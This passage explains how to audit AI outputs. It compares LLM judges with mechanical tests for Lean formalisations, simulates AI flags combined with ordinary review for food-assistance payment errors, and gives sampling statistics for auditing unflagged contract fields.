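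*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) adds mechanical tests to AI judges that check translations of mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. One test calculates both sides of an equation at sample points. Another looks for statements that are true only because their assumptions contradict each other. The next table gives results for 471 statements about special functions, 289 of which were wrong.

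| Method | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Right statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 178 | 28 (15.7%) | 17.6% |
| LeanScorer, an AI judge that scores each part | 93 | 10 (10.8%) | 54.4% |
| AI judges and mechanical tests | 105 | 5 (4.8%) | 45.1% |

The combined method improves on GPT-5.5 partly because it accepts fewer statements. LeanScorer is a fairer comparison because it accepted only slightly fewer statements than the combined method. It still accepted twice as many wrong ones.

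The numerical test also found errors in the reference labels. In a set of graduate-level problems, it flagged 41 statements that the set's creators had labelled correct, and experts found a defect in every one. In one case, the translation was faithful but the original statement was false. All the AI judges passed it, but the numerical test found a counterexample.

Mechanical tests cover only what someone can calculate. A numerical test can pass an equation that fails at a few isolated points, and many statements, such as those about infinite sums, can't be tested numerically. In the contracts, a date calculation can't catch a wrong notice period that is consistent with everything else in the record, so the company still has to audit the fields that pass.

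### Keeping some ordinary review

Keeping some ordinary checks is another way to find unflagged errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* simulates this for food assistance, although the AI there flags caseworkers' mistakes rather than its own. The AI can flag a wage that a caseworker copied wrongly from a payslip, but not a job that the applicant never mentioned.

In the combined design, reviewers check the flags first and then search unflagged cases, starting with those that a statistical model rates as most likely to contain an error. The goal was to bring payment errors below 6% of benefits in the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above that level. AI flags alone achieved this in 19 jurisdictions, ordinary review alone in 25, and the combined design in 26. Ordinary review typically cost about seven times as much as the combined design.

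Ordinary review also limited the harm from overestimating what the AI could detect. When the simulation assumed that the AI could detect fewer kinds of error, flags alone succeeded in only 14 jurisdictions, but flags combined with ordinary review still succeeded in 25. These results depend on assumed detection and correction rates, and nobody has yet tested such a system on real cases.

In the District of Columbia, the combined design removed 55% of the error dollars, just short of the 57% it needed to remove. One reason is that reviewers checked only the flagged problem in each flagged case. A contract reviewer who has opened a document to check its notice period could also check the end date with little extra effort.

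Every month, states also draw a random sample of households in the food assistance program for an audit. Auditors re-examine the files, interview the recipients again and collect new information, so they can find errors that rereading the files would miss. A contract auditor who only rereads the scan can't discover that someone forgot to scan an amendment, so the company should ask suppliers for complete copies of a few contracts. The simulation also used past audit records to train the statistical model that ranks unflagged cases. The contract company could use its own audits in the same way, to learn which unflagged fields to check.

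### When to repeat the audit

A change of model, prompt or document type calls for a new audit and a new test of the threshold, as does an unexpected change in the share of flagged fields. That share is easy to track, but it can change for different reasons. A batch of poor scans might raise it from 20% to 26%, which gives reviewers more work but may leave the unflagged fields as reliable as before. A drop to 12% after a model update could mean that the model has improved, or only that it now assigns higher confidence to the same answers.

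The flag rate can hold steady while unflagged errors increase. Suppose a large supplier moves the notice period to an annex, and the model takes 200 wrong values from the main text with a confidence of 96. The program still flags about 20% of fields, but unflagged errors rise from 150 to 350, and the error rate among unflagged fields rises from 1.9% to 4.4%.

A small audit of every batch can catch such changes, though not always quickly. If the company audits 100 unflagged fields per batch and investigates when it finds five or more errors, about 4% of batches will cause a false alarm. If the error rate doubles, the company has only a 32% chance of noticing in the first batch. If it instead audits 400 fields and investigates at 13 or more errors, the false alarm rate is about the same, and the chance of noticing rises to about 73%. The company can combine the results of small audits over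 several batches, but only while the model, prompt and documents stay the same.

Once the errors found in an audit are corrected, the audit's error rate no longer describes the whole batch. *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (2026), which removed faulty items from a set of test questions after a human audit, notes that estimating the remaining defects would take a separate sample. If the audit was a simple random sample and the company only corrects the individual errors, it can calculate how many remain. For example, if it audits 800 of the 8,000 unflagged fields and corrects 15 errors, it can expect about 135 more in the 7,200 fields it hasn't checked. If it also uses those 15 errors to rewrite the prompt or add a mechanical test, it needs a fresh sample, because the old one came from a system it no longer uses.
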